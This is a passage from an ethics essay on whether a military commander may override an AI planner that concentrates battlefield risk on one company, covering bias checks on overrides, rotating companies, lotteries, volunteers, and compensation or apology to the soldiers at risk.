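He can tell company 3's soldiers that he asked each of them to accept a small risk so that 100 others would not face a very large one. Many soldiers would respect that answer, and it would be a better one if they had agreed to such a policy beforehand. But they would have to agree out of solidarity, because a soldier who does not know which company will go to the ridge is safer under plan B.

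### Whether the commander may decide

Simpson thinks AI planners will move much of the responsibility for decisions from commanders to the institutions that test and approve the software, because a commander who has confirmed that the planner suits the situation can do little except accept its recommendation. The argument is good for forecasts, which a testing office is better placed to check than a commander is. But approving a planner because it predicts deaths accurately does not settle how soldiers should share danger.

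Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, gives a different reason to distrust overrides. In his example, soldiers have a report linking a threat to a white van, but any particular white van may be harmless, so someone has to weigh the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing innocent people. Santoro thinks an army should decide how to balance these risks in advance, through its doctrine and rules of engagement, because a person under pressure is likely to decide badly and inconsistently.

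Santoro's argument is strongest when people have only seconds to act, but a commander choosing between plans A and B may have hours. Still, he is right that soldiers should not have to depend on each commander's private view of fairness. An army could set a limit on how many additional expected deaths a commander may accept for a fairer plan. A commander who thought the limit was wrong in a particular case could ask a superior to change it. If the army has set no limit and has told commanders that they remain in charge, it has left the decision to them.

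Santoro also wants people to watch for signs that a system is going wrong in general. If a planner keeps sending the same company to the ridge, the commander has reason to intervene even if no single recommendation would justify intervening.

Another defense of the commander's role appeals to dignity. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for their dignity can require a human to take responsibility for the decision, even if experts agree that the AI's answer is right. This is a reason for the commander to make the decision himself, but he would also be doing that if he chose plan B.

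Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, worry that commanders who constantly defer to AI will lose what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation. They think this could happen even if the AI made decisions more accurate. French and Lindsay compare this to the US Naval Academy, which stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars and later brought the course back, partly so that officers would notice when electronic navigation failed. Commanders need similar practice at judging fairness, but they can get it in exercises, and nobody should die in a real battle to give them that practice.

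### When fairness is an excuse

A commander may call a plan unfair because he distrusts machines, or because the planner has chosen a company he particularly likes. He may not realize that this is his reason.

People don't always distrust machines. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets an aircraft-identification task and then offered them advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study were also about as likely to follow a robot as a human. But most of these cadets had grown up with computers, and older commanders may react differently.

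Meincke and colleagues found much more distrust among the general public. They divided 642 people into three groups and asked about the same set of ethical questions:

| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The questions only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

A staff can therefore test for distrust by hiding where a plan came from. If the commander would accept plan B from his own officers but not from an AI, he is objecting to its source rather than to how it shares the risk. The staff should sometimes present human and AI plans together without labels, so that the commander cannot guess which is which.

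Hiding a plan's source does not reveal a commander's favouritism towards his old regiment, because he might reject any plan that endangers it, wherever the plan came from. The staff can also replace the companies' names with numbers, as long as they still tell him what he needs to know about each company's training and earlier service. If he accepts a plan for "company 7" and changes his mind when he learns which company it is, he should have to explain why.

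It also helps if he writes down, before he sees any plans, how many additional expected deaths he would accept to reduce a company's risk from 40% to 6%. If he writes five but later wants to accept 20, something else may be influencing him. A record of all his overrides would show whether he objects to concentrated risk in general or only when it falls on certain units.

An override can pass these checks and still be wrong, because a completely impartial commander can accept too many deaths for the sake of fairness.

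### Asking for a fairer plan

Another plan may share risk more fairly than plan B while losing fewer lives than plan A. A commander who dislikes plan B can therefore ask the planner for other plans that reduce the highest individual risk. This fits French and Lindsay's view that AI should generate options for people to choose from.

Suppose several companies could take turns on the ridge. Each handover would expose soldiers to enemy fire and add four expected deaths, and the companies would share the total risk equally.

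| Companies taking turns | Risk for each of their soldiers | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan B) | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 22% | 44 |
| 3 | 16% | 48 |
| 4 | 13% | 52 |
| 6 | 10% | 60 |

Each handover adds four deaths, but the first reduces the highest risk by 18 points and the second by 6. With six companies, the plan has the same 60 expected deaths as plan A, but its highest risk is greater, so a commander willing to accept that many deaths could spread the danger more evenly with plan A.

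If two companies take turns, a soldier in the first is 18 points safer than under plan B, but a soldier in the second is 22 points less safe. A strict comparison of individual complaints would therefore favour plan B. With three companies, the figures are 24 and 16, and the comparison favours taking turns. It would still favour plan A over turns among two, three or four companies. But for anyone who limits how many extra deaths they would accept for the sake of fairness, three companies could now share the danger with eight additional expected deaths instead of 20.

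Endörfer quotes a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that supports looking for such plans. Under this principle, if people can get a similar benefit with less risk, those at risk can reasonably reject a rule that does not require reducing it. An army that had not asked its planner for alternatives would find it hard to justify plan B to the company on the ridge.

### Lots and volunteers

A draw makes the choice of company fairer but does not reduce the danger on the ridge. It can be worth holding even if the planner has found a slightly better company. Suppose 40 deaths are expected if the planner's choice is sent to the ridge, and 41 if any of four other companies is sent. An equal-chance draw among the five would average 40.8 expected deaths, 0.8 more than the planner's choice.

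The commander could also ask for volunteers. He should first tell everyone the planner's estimate of the risk, but not which company it has chosen, since that company's soldiers might then feel they had to step forward. A group of 100 volunteers from different companies might fight less well than a company that had trained together. If their risk of dying were 45% instead of 40%, there would be five more expected deaths, which might be acceptable for the sake of sending people who had chosen to go.

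### What the army owes the ridge company

If the commander keeps plan B, he should explain it to the company, before the battle if secrecy allows and afterwards if not. He may not be able to explain how the planner reached its forecast, but he can say how much risk the company faced and how many more deaths he expected under plan A. This would at least prevent the problem Simpson describes, where soldiers do not know that a plan has moved danger onto them.

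If the army compensates people, it must decide whether to pay for the risk or for the harm. In Endörfer's example, ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of severe injury from falling debris. One of them, a farmer called Jeb, loses an arm, and it would take $500,000 to make up for his injury. Paying everyone 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person who is injured. But Endörfer thinks it would be callous to give Jeb 50 cents and say that nobody owes him anything more. He uses this to criticise the ex ante view, on which it is hard to explain why Jeb should get the larger payment.

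In the ridge case, an army could likewise pay each of the 100 soldiers $200,000 before the battle, or pay $500,000 to the family of each soldier who dies. The expected cost is $20 million either way. Endörfer's argument favours paying the families, because soldiers who return unhurt have lost much less. Some payment in advance still seems fair, since the survivors also faced the danger.

Compensation works less well here than in Jeb's case. Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had not happened. No payment can do that for someone who has died. An army therefore cannot make plan B acceptable simply by promising to pay for the deaths, and it should not offer money instead of looking for a safer plan.

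Endörfer also points out that people can have a claim to compensation even if nobody has wronged them. So the commander can decide to help the ridge company's soldiers and their families without first settling whether plan B wrongs the company. They should get medical care and financial support either way, because they suffered so that others could be safe.

An apology, unlike compensation, admits a wrong. Suppose the commander discovers just before the attack that the planner chose the company because of a false readiness rating, and there is no time to send another company. If changing to plan A would add 20 expected deaths, he should probably go ahead with plan B. But the army has wronged the company by choosing it on false grounds, and owes its soldiers an apology and a corrected record as well as compensation. The same would be true if a prejudiced officer had chosen them.

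The staff also has to enter the survivors' claim to be spared next time into the planner as a constraint. Otherwise the planner may recommend their company again, because it now has more experience of holding a ridge than any other company.
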